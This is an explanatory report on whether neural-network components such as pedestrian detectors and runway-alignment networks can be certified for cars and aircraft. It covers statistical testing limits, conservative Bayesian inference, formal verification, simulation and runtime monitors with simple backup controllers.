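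An attacker with access to a neural network can calculate a change to an image that will make the network misclassify it. Researchers have also fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers. The National Academies found that the best image classifiers on RobustBench, a standard test that uses deliberately altered images, got little more than 70% correct. Accidental disturbances, such as a scratched lens or a badly calibrated camera, are far less likely to produce the worst possible combination of pixels. But they are far more common than attacks, and a reviewer looking at the images has no good way to judge which ones matter.

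### Every update is a new component

When engineers change one line of ordinary code, they can usually work out which functions it affects and focus their testing there. Retraining, however, can change every weight in a neural network. If developers add images of wheelchair users to the training data, the new version may detect wheelchair users reliably but miss cyclists that the old version detected easily.

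In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) treat a model retrained on data from service as a new model that replaces the old one. Developers also often remove connections or store the weights with fewer digits to fit a network onto a small computer, and this can affect the output. In *Towards certifiable AI in aviation*, Bello, Geißler and colleagues (2024) warn that once developers have optimised and frozen a network for aircraft use, any change reopens the entire qualification process.

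AVSI recommends that developers collect data from aircraft in service, retrain the network on the ground, verify the new version and have it certified again before installing it. This procedure is compatible with existing standards, but it is expensive, and networks need it more often than most avionics software does. The National Academies argue that systems in open environments must keep adapting because they will encounter new kinds of objects even within their operational domain. If a car manufacturer avoids recertification by not retraining the network, its cars keep using a detector trained for streets as they were several years ago.

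### Harm without a mistake

ARP4761A, the aviation guideline for safety assessment, defines an error as a wrong or omitted action by a manufacturer, crew member or maintenance person, or as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Luettig and colleagues argue that a learned component can fail without any such error if its surroundings change after development.

Suppose electric scooters become popular two years after a car goes on sale. The riders stand upright but move as fast as cyclists, and the car's neural network fails to detect some of them. Its weights have not changed since the car left the factory. Like a hardware failure, this failure appears over time, but nothing has worn out. Avižienis and colleagues' terminology could classify the missing scooters as a specification fault. That may be accurate, but it doesn't help the developers much, because it amounts to blaming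 them for not predicting scooters.

Engineers call this mismatch between the training data and the data encountered in service "distribution shift". Gaps in the training data can also cause it, as when the operational domain includes heavy rain but few of the training images show it. Developers often simulate dangerous scenes because they can't easily stage them, and the simulated images can also cause distribution shift if they differ from real ones.

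A network's miss rate can rise simply because rare cases become more common. Training normally reduces the average error, so it can make a network worse on a small group in order to improve it on a large one. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 people in a set of images use wheelchairs. A network that misses all 20 and finds everyone else has a miss rate of 0.2%. Outside a rehabilitation clinic where one pedestrian in ten uses a wheelchair, the same network misses 10% of people.

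ADIMA's network usually gave high confidence scores to things it had not been trained on, when reliably low scores would have been more useful. The developers measured 20 LEDs of each of four colours, 20 times each, and the network classified all 1,600 measurements correctly. When they connected a motor or left the socket empty, it still named an LED colour every time, usually with a confidence close to 100%. It could only choose among the four colours, and its confidence values had to add up to 100%. In the safety assessment, sending power to the wrong kind of device was a potential fire hazard.

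The developers had added a second network in front of the first to reject unfamiliar devices. It rejected the motors and empty sockets, but let through a different type of green LED that behaved electrically like a blue one. A car that has to recognise when it has left its operational domain faces the same problem on a larger scale. The National Academies note that if the car uses a camera and another network to check for fog, errors in that network also threaten safety.

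### How far the gap analyses agree

The American and European aerospace standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up a joint committee to write a standard for machine learning. Before drafting it, the committee compared the existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems with a typical machine-learning development process. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), published in Europe as EUROCAE's *ER-022*, presents the comparison and lists the concerns that a future means of compliance must address. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, like AVSI, concluded that traditional development assurance alone does not give adequate confidence.

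Luettig and colleagues, at the University of Stuttgart, started from the applications, narrowing 246 articles on AI in aerospace to 70. They then went through the aviation standards one by one and tried two newer approaches to certification on ADIMA. Their most distinctive finding concerns the safety assessment, which sits above the software standard. Engineers routinely include hardware failure rates in their calculations for the whole aircraft, but they can't yet do the same for a neural network because how to calculate its reliability is still an open research question.

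These analyses are not entirely independent. An engineer from Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, led the AVSI project, and another co-wrote the paper by Bezzecchi and colleagues. Most of the evidence comes from comparing documents, and ADIMA is a rare worked case. A National Academies committee looked more broadly, at cars, medical robots and power grids, using knowledge up to the end of 2024. It concluded that learned components are not yet good enough for safety-critical use, because the statistical methods behind them give too little weight to rare events and nobody can be sure that a component will work equally well in all the conditions it may meet.

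The National Academies illustrate the gap by comparing 97% accuracy on a well-known image benchmark, reported in a 2019 paper, with a permitted error rate of 10⁻⁹. The comparison is loose because the 97% refers to individual images, whereas aviation's 10⁻⁹ refers to catastrophic failures per flight hour. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may find the same person a fraction of a second later, well before the car has to brake. The gap is still enormous, but measuring it properly requires statistical evidence about the whole function in its operating conditions.

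### Where the existing standards are enough

These problems arguably matter less than they seem to. Standards exist to make functions safe, so an assessor has less need to know what each weight does if a failure would do little harm or if engineers can thoroughly check the function's behaviour from outside.

DO-178C already takes this approach for less critical software. At DAL D, where a failure has only minor effects, it mainly requires tests showing that the software meets its high-level requirements. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes software at this level as a "black box". Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, has since used this route for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA agreed to a means of compliance within its existing framework. The pilots make the decision, so a poor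 recommendation does little harm. The network also replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can compare its answers with the algorithm's.

Cofer thinks some simple networks could qualify even at DAL A. They would need a small number of numerical inputs with known limits, and their developers would have to supply additional evidence about the data and training. With so few inputs, engineers can test at very small intervals or use mathematical proof. The two-neuron detector has only two inputs, and testing it at every centimetre up to three metres would take about 90,000 runs, which a computer could finish almost immediately. But exhaustive testing helps only when engineers know the right answers, and it would not make this detector usable because nobody can say whether an object 1.3 metres tall and 1.1 metres wide is a person.

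Existing standards also work when machine learning is used only on the ground. Engineers might use it to find good settings for a flight controller, then put those fixed settings into conventional software. AVSI considers the usual verification methods adequate here because the learning algorithm never runs on the aircraft.

Aviation regulators already accept statistical requirements for equipment that is sometimes wrong. Luettig and colleagues cite two examples. One requirement for satellite navigation is a position accuracy of 0.124 nautical miles with 95% probability. For automatic landing, an applicant can demonstrate performance with a programme of test approaches, and one permitted method requires at least 46 successful approaches. However, the engineers who plan landing tests know which conditions to vary, including the wind and the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The developers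 of a person detector have no comparable list of everything that can change a person's appearance.

The National Academies likewise say that regulated industries already have software processes considered adequate for some types of machine learning, though perhaps not for generative AI. Those processes are poorly suited to a camera-based detector that applies the brakes, because its failure can kill someone, its input contains millions of pixel values, and no older algorithm can supply the right answers. Cofer is optimistic about simple networks but expects vision to remain difficult in applications that require the highest levels of assurance.

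## Can testing or proof show that a learned component is safe enough?

Engineers who cannot interpret a network's weights can still run it for a long time and count the failures. They can also use mathematics to estimate its error rate on new images from its results on a test set, or to prove that it never produces certain outputs. Many developers add simulated driving, which costs less than real driving.

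### How long a failure-free test has to run

Suppose a component has a constant probability *p* of failing in each trial, such as an hour of flight or a mile of driving. Its chance of completing *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is approximately e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. Testers want the test to be long enough that such a component has only a 5% chance of passing. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives *n* = ln 20 / *p*, or about 3/*p* trials.

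If the component passes, its makers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below *p*, meaning that a component with a rate of *p* or worse would have failed the test at least 95 times in 100. The probability that the component is safe also depends on what people knew about it before the test, so it need not be 95%.

| Claim | Highest failure rate | Failure-free evidence needed | Time for one unit running non-stop |
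|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 2, low demand | 10⁻² per demand | 300 demands | Depends on the test |
| SIL 1, continuous | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| SIL 3, continuous | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic failure of an aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |
| Deaths on US roads in 2013 | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 1,250 years at 25 mph |

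Testing alone can support the more modest safety claims. A plant operator can trigger an emergency shutdown 300 times, and 100 copies of a continuous SIL 1 function would together complete the required 300,000 hours in about four months. But nobody can test an aeroplane for long enough before it enters service to support the stricter claims made for it.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, made the road figure well known. They calculated that 100 driverless cars travelling day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. The figure assumes no deaths, but even a very safe fleet will eventually have some. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million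 miles can be enough for claims about them.

In December 2025, a contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in a little more than five months and 8.8 billion in 14 years. This is a fair objection to the 400 years, but a carmaker would have to put 100,000 cars on public roads before it had the evidence meant to justify doing so.

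The arithmetic also assumes that someone notices every failure. If a detector misses a person who then steps back onto the pavement, no crash report records it. If the car brakes and nobody is hurt, analysts have to work out what would have happened without braking to tell whether it was necessary. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that logs that record failures without distinguishing misses from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

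### Two results from 1993

Engineers had already met these limits with hand-written software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers would wait 1.14 million years for a single failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

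Some engineers hoped to save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than one in a thousand after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. The remaining bugs rarely cause failures, so each takes longer to find than the one before.

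Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion from probability theory. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, someone with no prior knowledge of it should give it a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of surviving another *t* hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, it therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000.

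A developer's good record gives only limited assurance about its next product. If all *n* products made by a method have been reliable enough, and the assessor again starts from ignorance, the probability that the next one will be too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this estimate was probably optimistic, because no two software projects are quite alike and nobody has a good measure of how similar they are.

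According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, but also recognises that engineers can hardly ever demonstrate such high reliability this way.

### How much prior evidence can save

Before a car is driven on the road, its makers have reviewed the design, tested it on a track and often added a simple emergency-stop system that does not use machine learning. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with road-test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify one, and when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that they assumed without evidence.

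Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less than a full prior distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which the assessor states little more than a goal *g* for the car's failure rate and a degree of confidence that the car already meets it. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least reassuring result. When testing produces no failures, the worst case is that a good car only just meets the goal, while a bad car's failure rate is only just above the claimed limit *p*, which makes it as hard as possible to detect.

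The calculation is easiest with odds. Each failure-free mile multiplies the odds in favour of the good car by about e^(*p* − *g*), so the number of miles needed is:

*n* = ln(target odds / prior odds) / (*p* − *g*)

Suppose the makers aimed for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and want 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, that it kills no more often than human drivers do. If the assessor is 90% confident that they achieved their goal, the prior odds are 9 to 1 and the formula gives 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the formula gives 476 million miles.

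Being 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver is a strong assumption to make before it has driven anywhere. If nobody can inspect the car's neural network, that confidence would have to rest mostly on other parts of the vehicle. Such confidence reduces the testing required, but not enough to make the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour practical to test. Even with 90% prior confidence that the failure rate is 100 times lower than that target, the formula requires about 750 million failure-free hours, or 86,000 years for one aircraft.

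Conservative inference also requires a lot of driving once deaths have occurred. Zhao and colleagues considered a fleet with 43 deaths whose makers want to claim a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. The RAND approach requires about 5 billion miles to support this claim, while conservative inference requires 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence.

### What remains after retraining

Strictly, a test supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out. The fleet of 100,000 cars would drive about 156 million miles in three months. If developers retrained its network every three months, no version would ever reach 275 million miles.

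Throwing away all the old evidence seems wasteful when the new version is probably better. Zhao and colleagues worked out how much of it survives. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the claim above, and its makers replace it with version B:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further failure-free miles that B needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
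| 80% | 170 million |

In the last row, B needs more than twice as many miles as A did, because the assessor began with 90% confidence that A met the strict goal but has only 80% confidence that B, the retrained network, is no worse than A. An assessor with direct evidence about B could reduce the miles needed by starting again from that evidence.

A change of surroundings also reduces how much earlier test evidence counts. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give a numerical example of an unchanged car moving from winter to summer driving in the same city. Even though the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. They have not yet extended this calculation to retrained software.

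Developers can at least look for what an update broke. Suppose the old detector missed 200 people in a test set and the new one misses 150. The new version might have found 110 of the people the old one missed, but missed 60 that the old one found. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that researchers call these 60 cases negative flips. It proposes comparing versions test by test, because an overall score hides such changes.

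*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that after a model changes materially, developers need new evidence about its outputs but can often keep their task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts. If the model is a person detector, they can therefore reuse the test images but not the old model's results.

### Bounds on the error rate for new images

Generalisation bounds promise something more economical than years of driving. Such a bound limits how far a network's error rate on new inputs can lie from the rate measured on a sample. For a fixed network and *n* independent test images, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality leads to:

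*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

Here *ε* is the largest acceptable difference between the two error rates, and *δ* is the accepted probability that the actual difference exceeds *ε*.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applied this to an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The safety assessment allows the learned component to miss one sign in 5,000. The component examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and reports a sign if the network detects it in at least six. If misses in different images are independent, the component meets its target as long as the network misses the sign in no more than 12.4% of images. Pai set the limit in testing at 10% and used half the difference between the two rates, 1.2 percentage points, as *ε*. With *δ* at one in a thousand, the formula gives a sample size of 26,393 images.

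That is a manageable number, and the example shows how a strict requirement on a system can become a loose one on a network. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent from one image to the next. Twelve images taken within a few seconds look much alike, and if a parked lorry half hides the sign in one, it probably does so in the others. In the extreme case, where the network either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, a miss rate of 12.4% per image means the component misses 12.4% of signs, about 600 times the limit.

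The number of images needed also grows with the square of the precision. A margin of 0.1 percentage points requires 3.8 million images, and a margin of 10⁻⁹ would require about 4 billion billion.

Bounds calculated from the training images are harder to use, because training has already chosen weights that suit those images. Some of these bounds use the size of the weights as a measure of how likely a network is to generalise. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, that reviewed such methods. The *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) warned that some of the measures correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network that looks better on one of these measures may do worse on new images.

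Every bound also assumes that the sample represents the conditions in service. MLEAP tested tools for checking whether a dataset is complete and representative. None was sufficient by itself, and all gave vague information that experts had to interpret. EASA had also run two joint studies with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing vision systems for aircraft. The second, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), makes any performance guarantee conditional on the inputs in service matching those identified during development. It also requires engineers to check that the guarantee still holds when the network is moved from the computer that trained it to the one on the aircraft. A bound can therefore support a safety argument, but engineers need separate evidence for its assumptions.

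### Proving what a network will never do

Formal verification can cover every possible input without running any of them. The detector with two neurons from the previous section is small enough to verify by hand. It calculates A = max(0, *h* − *w*) and B = max(0, *h* + *w* − 1) from an object's height and width in metres, and reports a person if 0.5A + 0.1B is above 0.6. Consider every object up to 1.1 metres tall and up to 3 metres wide. Each neuron is either zero or positive, which leaves four cases:

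- If both are zero, the score is 0.
- If only A is positive, the score is 0.5(*h* − *w*), which is at most 0.55.
- If only B is positive, the score is 0.1(*h* + *w* − 1), which is at most 0.31.
- If both are positive, the score is 0.6*h* − 0.4*w* − 0.1, which is at most 0.56.

No score reaches 0.6, so the detector never reports an object in this range as a person, and the range includes most four-year-olds. Testing could have found one missed child, but the proof shows that the detector misses every child in the range.

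The number of cases doubles with each neuron, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) developed a program that avoids splitting most neurons into cases. They applied it to 45 networks of 300 neurons each, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of the drone and another aircraft. It outputs advice to turn left or right, either weakly or strongly, or to carry on because the drone is clear of conflict.

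The program proved that most of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. It also found an input for which a network violated another desired property. Some of the proofs took more than a day.

The tools have improved greatly since then. The ACAS Xu networks became a standard task in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verification, where the best tools settle such questions in under two minutes each. By 2022 the competition also included an image classifier with 138 million weights. The questions about it covered changes ranging from a single altered pixel to tiny changes across a whole image.

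ACAS Xu suits this method because its inputs are quantities such as angles and speeds, so an engineer can write "directly ahead and approaching" as a range of values. Its networks also imitate lookup tables that already contain an answer for each situation. Engineers have no such specification for a person in a camera image, so verifiers usually prove robustness instead, meaning that the network's answer for a particular labelled image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This rules out the invisible alterations described earlier, at least around that image. But if the network misses a person in the original image, the proof may only show that it also misses them in every slight variation.

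### Cheap proofs for ordinary code

Formal verification of hand-written programs used to be too expensive for most projects. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's October 2026 announcement *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reports that its model Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude first fixed bugs that prevented a proof. A computer can check these proofs, so users don't have to trust the model that wrote them. One result is that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

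Developers may soon be able to prove at reasonable cost that the ordinary code around a network, such as the library that does its arithmetic, calculates correctly and never crashes. The network could still give a wheelchair user the wrong score, even if the library did all the arithmetic correctly.

"No memory error" has an exact definition that applies to almost any program. Better AI provers may handle much larger networks than today's tools can, but to verify a person detector they would still need an exact statement of what it should do. Littlewood and Strigini made a related point in 1993, that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings rather than to the product in the real world. That description can be fairly close to reality for a braking controller, but not for a street seen through a camera.

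### Does simulation fill the gap?

Developers can test their software over far more miles in simulation than on roads. The driverless taxi operator Waymo (2023) had covered just over one million miles without a human driver by 2023, and it cited tens of billions of miles in simulation. If a simulated mile counted as much as a real one, that would exceed even Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles.

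In simulation, developers can have a child run out from behind a bus a million times without endangering anyone. They know the correct response because they set up the scene, and they can skip the uneventful miles. Butler and Finelli showed how much time this kind of skipping can save, using the example of a system that receives one input a day. If testers could check ten inputs a second, they could test it to a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission in about 16 months instead of a million years. Butler and Finelli warned that such slow systems are rare among real-time controls, but a vehicle also needs to brake for a pedestrian only occasionally.

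Simulated miles are evidence of a person detector's safety only if the simulation meets three conditions. Its images must affect the network as real ones do, including details such as glare on a wet road. Dangerous scenes must come up about as often as they do in traffic, or the developers must correct for the difference. Other road users must also respond realistically, because a pedestrian who sees a car slowing down may walk faster or stop.

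Developers can partly check a simulator by recreating recorded drives and comparing the detector's mistakes in simulation with its mistakes on the road. If it misses the same people in both, they have some reason to trust the simulator in common situations. They can't make this comparison for events too rare to appear in the recordings, which are the events they wanted the simulator for. To confirm that simulated deaths occur at the right rate, they would need to know the real rate, which again takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

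Even a small doubt about the simulator limits how low a failure rate it can demonstrate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it omits some condition, such as low sun on fresh snow, that makes a function fail once in 100,000 hours. The expected failure rate is then at least 1% of 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, however long the simulation runs. That is 100 times the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure. A 1% doubt is hardly excessive, since Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are "so often wrong".

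Simulation is much better at finding failures than at showing there are none. When a simulated detector misses a child beside a bus, engineers can repeat the scene on a test track with a dummy and see whether the real detector misses it too. A simulation that finds no failures can also raise the prior confidence used in Zhao and colleagues' calculation. Raising it from 10% to 90% would reduce the real driving needed by 407 million miles, if an assessor trusted the simulator enough to accept that increase.

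## How do engineers build a safe system around a component they cannot certify?

When neither testing nor proof can show that a network detects every person, engineers can design the rest of the vehicle so that missing someone rarely leads to a collision. They limit where the vehicle drives, add other kinds of sensors and let simpler equipment overrule the network. A certifier can then base most of its confidence on the conventional parts.

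Classical certification of a critical component requires engineers to understand its behaviour almost completely, which *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) considers infeasible for machine learning. The paper instead recommends trusting the learned component as little as possible and surrounding it with layers of less complex systems that guard against its mistakes. Conventional methods can give high confidence in at least some of those layers. The rival approach tries to make the network itself trustworthy. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) objects that attention has shifted from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and argues that this is the wrong way round.

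### Narrowing the conditions

A narrow operational design domain is often the easiest defence, because it excludes scenes on which the network might fail. A low speed limit also gives the vehicle more time to recover from a late detection. With hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop once the brakes engage, while a shuttle at 15 km/h needs about one metre.

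The FAA-sponsored report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a small network that uses camera images to estimate how far an aeroplane is from the runway's centre line after touchdown, and which way it is pointing. The network's developers trained several versions on images from a flight simulator. The version trained only on afternoon images had an average squared error of 3.3 on new afternoon images and 69 on night images, so an operator could avoid its worst errors by not using it after dark.

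Bloomfield and Rushby suggest going further and dividing a domain into "micro-ODDs", small sets of conditions that require less trust in perception. The runway data partly support this. In the morning, in the afternoon and under overcast skies, versions trained for each condition made smaller errors than one trained on all conditions. At night, the specialised version had a larger error, 21.6 against 15.7 for the general version.

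The vehicle also has to detect when it leaves its domain. It can use a clock to keep to permitted hours, such as afternoons, and a map with satellite positioning to keep to permitted streets. For poor visibility, *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that uses its own sensors to check for conditions such as low light. This works only for conditions that engineers already know are harmful.

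### Switching to a simple backup

In many control systems, a complex controller normally runs the system and a simpler one can take over. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main controller performs well over a wide range of conditions, and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design. Engineers call this arrangement a simplex architecture. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces it to papers from 1998 and 2001, the second of which describes using "simplicity to control complexity".

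The standards organisation ASTM International has turned the idea into requirements for aircraft, mainly drones. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known as F3269, uses the term "complex function" for the part that nobody has assured, which may be a neural network or a commercial product without development records. Developers build four other parts around it:

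- An input manager checks incoming data, for example that a compass heading lies between 0 and 360 degrees, and compares measurements with one another.
- A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, the complex function's output or both with set limits.
- A recovery function, such as a basic autopilot, can keep the aircraft safe by itself.
- A switch passes on the output of either the complex function or a recovery function, never both.

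The monitor needs an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and an inner one, the trigger threshold, that leaves the recovery function enough time to act. Suppose a drone is descending at 50 metres per second, the monitor and switch take one second to react, and the recovery function reduces the descent speed by 20 metres per second every second. The drone loses 50 metres before the recovery starts and another 62.5 metres before it levels out. The threshold must therefore be at least 112.5 metres above the lowest permitted height, plus a margin.

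Once the drone is back inside the threshold, the monitor can return control to the complex function. If the fault persists, the recovery function keeps control. If the drone crosses the outer boundary, the arrangement has failed. A threshold set too cautiously causes needless takeovers, so ASTM recommends that designers specify an acceptable rate of false alarms and prevent rapid switching between the two functions.

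Designers also have to map where the protection works. For each combination of speed, height and other relevant conditions, they determine whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour and whether a recovery function can deal with it. They may use the system only where both are true.

An appendix to the standard describes a system on US Air Force F-16s that prevents collisions with the ground. In this system, the pilot is the unassured function. If a crash is imminent because the pilot is disoriented or unconscious, an autopilot takes over, steers away from the ground and then hands control back. The monitor can detect the danger from the aircraft's height, speed and direction, without information about the pilot's condition.

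This arrangement could also let developers retrain the network with fewer changes to the certification, because the monitor and the recovery function keep the aircraft safe. ASTM still advises designers not to use a monitor to make up for a poor complex function. Fenn and colleagues point out that under current aviation practice, if the monitor and backup have to meet DAL A, the network must meet at least DAL C. The monitor must also detect every failure condition of the network in all operating conditions, and no failure of the network may disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think engineers could in principle keep network failures from disabling the monitor, but they find it unclear whether a system with a learned component can meet the other two conditions.

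### One shared cause

A monitor could make unhandled failures very rare if its misses are independent of what made the monitored component fail. For example, if a person detector fails once in 10,000 hours and its monitor independently misses one failure in 1,000, the rate of unhandled failures is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one in 10 million hours.

Now suppose that 1% of the detector's failures have a cause that also defeats the monitor. The monitor still catches all but one in 1,000 of the other 99%, so the rate becomes:

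10⁻⁴ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

That is about eleven times worse, or one unhandled failure in 910,000 hours. Almost all of it comes from the shared causes, so a better monitor hardly helps:

| Failures that also defeat the monitor | Share of other failures that the monitor misses | Average time between unhandled failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million hours |
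| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 910,000 hours |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 million hours |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 5 million hours |

Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when one problem makes both the detector and its monitor fail. Low sun can blind a camera that both use, and a power fault can shut both down. The shared cause can also be less visible. For example, developers who forgot electric scooters when they collected training images will probably forget them when they write the monitor's rules.

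Measuring independence takes about as long as testing the whole system. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one real failure in 1,000, engineers would need to see it catch about 3,000 in a row. The detector fails once in 10,000 hours, so this would take 30 million hours, as long as demonstrating a system failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour directly. Engineers can save time by creating failures artificially, but only the kinds they have thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise argue that engineers cannot validate the assumption that failures are independent. In practice, engineers look for shared causes of failure and remove those they find, for example by giving the monitor its own power supply and a different sensor.

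### Watching a network that detects people

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a runtime monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The monitor checked that when the network classified something within 30 metres ahead as a pedestrian, the network's confidence stayed above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 31 of 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke the safety requirement without any sign of trouble. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, glare made the network lose a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor detected that a pedestrian it had been tracking had disappeared.

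In the other two cases, the network confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that the network must not label a real pedestrian as a statue. That rule is useful in a simulator, where the software has a record of what every object is, but a monitor on a real street would itself need to recognise the pedestrian. The monitor would also have nothing to track if the network never detected the person at all.

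The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but Yang and Wang calculate that, with so few trials, the true rate could be as high as 3.6%, or one scenario in 28. That would be far too many emergency stops for a car in traffic. The results are encouraging but fall far short of the figures in the worked example.

Other monitors compare each new image with the training data and raise an alarm if it looks too unfamiliar. Fenn and colleagues note that many of these monitors are themselves neural networks, so engineers have a second network to assure. These monitors also don't catch failures on images that look ordinary.

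Redundant sensors avoid some of these problems because they rely on different physics. Glare does not affect radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, works in the dark. But engineers must decide what the car does when the sensors disagree. Suppose a camera system and a radar system each miss one person in 100, independently. If the car brakes when either reports a person, it misses only one in 10,000, but it also brakes for every false alarm from either system. If it brakes only when both report a person, most false alarms disappear, but it misses almost two people in 100.

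### Where a backup stops helping

All of this assumes there is something safe to switch to. A car can usually slow down and stop, although stopping in a tunnel or on a level crossing creates a new hazard. An aeroplane that has just touched down at high speed has to keep steering. In their runway example, Paul and colleagues rate both wrong steering and loss of steering as catastrophic. They put a filter in front of the network to block unfamiliar images, which prevents some wrong outputs but can leave the aircraft with no output at all.

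Their hypothetical design therefore has three cameras, each with its own perception unit. If all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles, the flight computer must announce a failure. A pilot could then take over, but one of their two scenarios has no pilot. If all three units use the same network, they may also agree on a wrong answer and never trigger the announcement. To keep steering safely, the aircraft would need another source of guidance, such as radio signals from the runway's landing system.

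Perception is harder to monitor than flight. The ground-collision monitor on the F-16 can use simple physics because the unsafe condition depends on height and motion. But to check whether a camera network has missed a person, a monitor has to find that person, which is the task engineers couldn't specify. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many guards will themselves need machine learning to perceive their surroundings, and that engineers will therefore need some assurance of the learned parts as well as defences around them.

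Sometimes engineers can change the task instead. The laser scanner on a warehouse robot stops it for any object that comes too close, so engineers don't have to specify what counts as a person. On a city street, the same rule would make a car brake for plastic bags and overhanging branches. A more limited technique, which Fenn and colleagues discuss, enlarges the box that a network draws around a detected object. Its inventors proved mathematically that, for the range of errors seen in training, the enlarged box contains the whole object. This protects a pedestrian whose arm sticks out of the original box, but it doesn't help if the network misses the pedestrian entirely.

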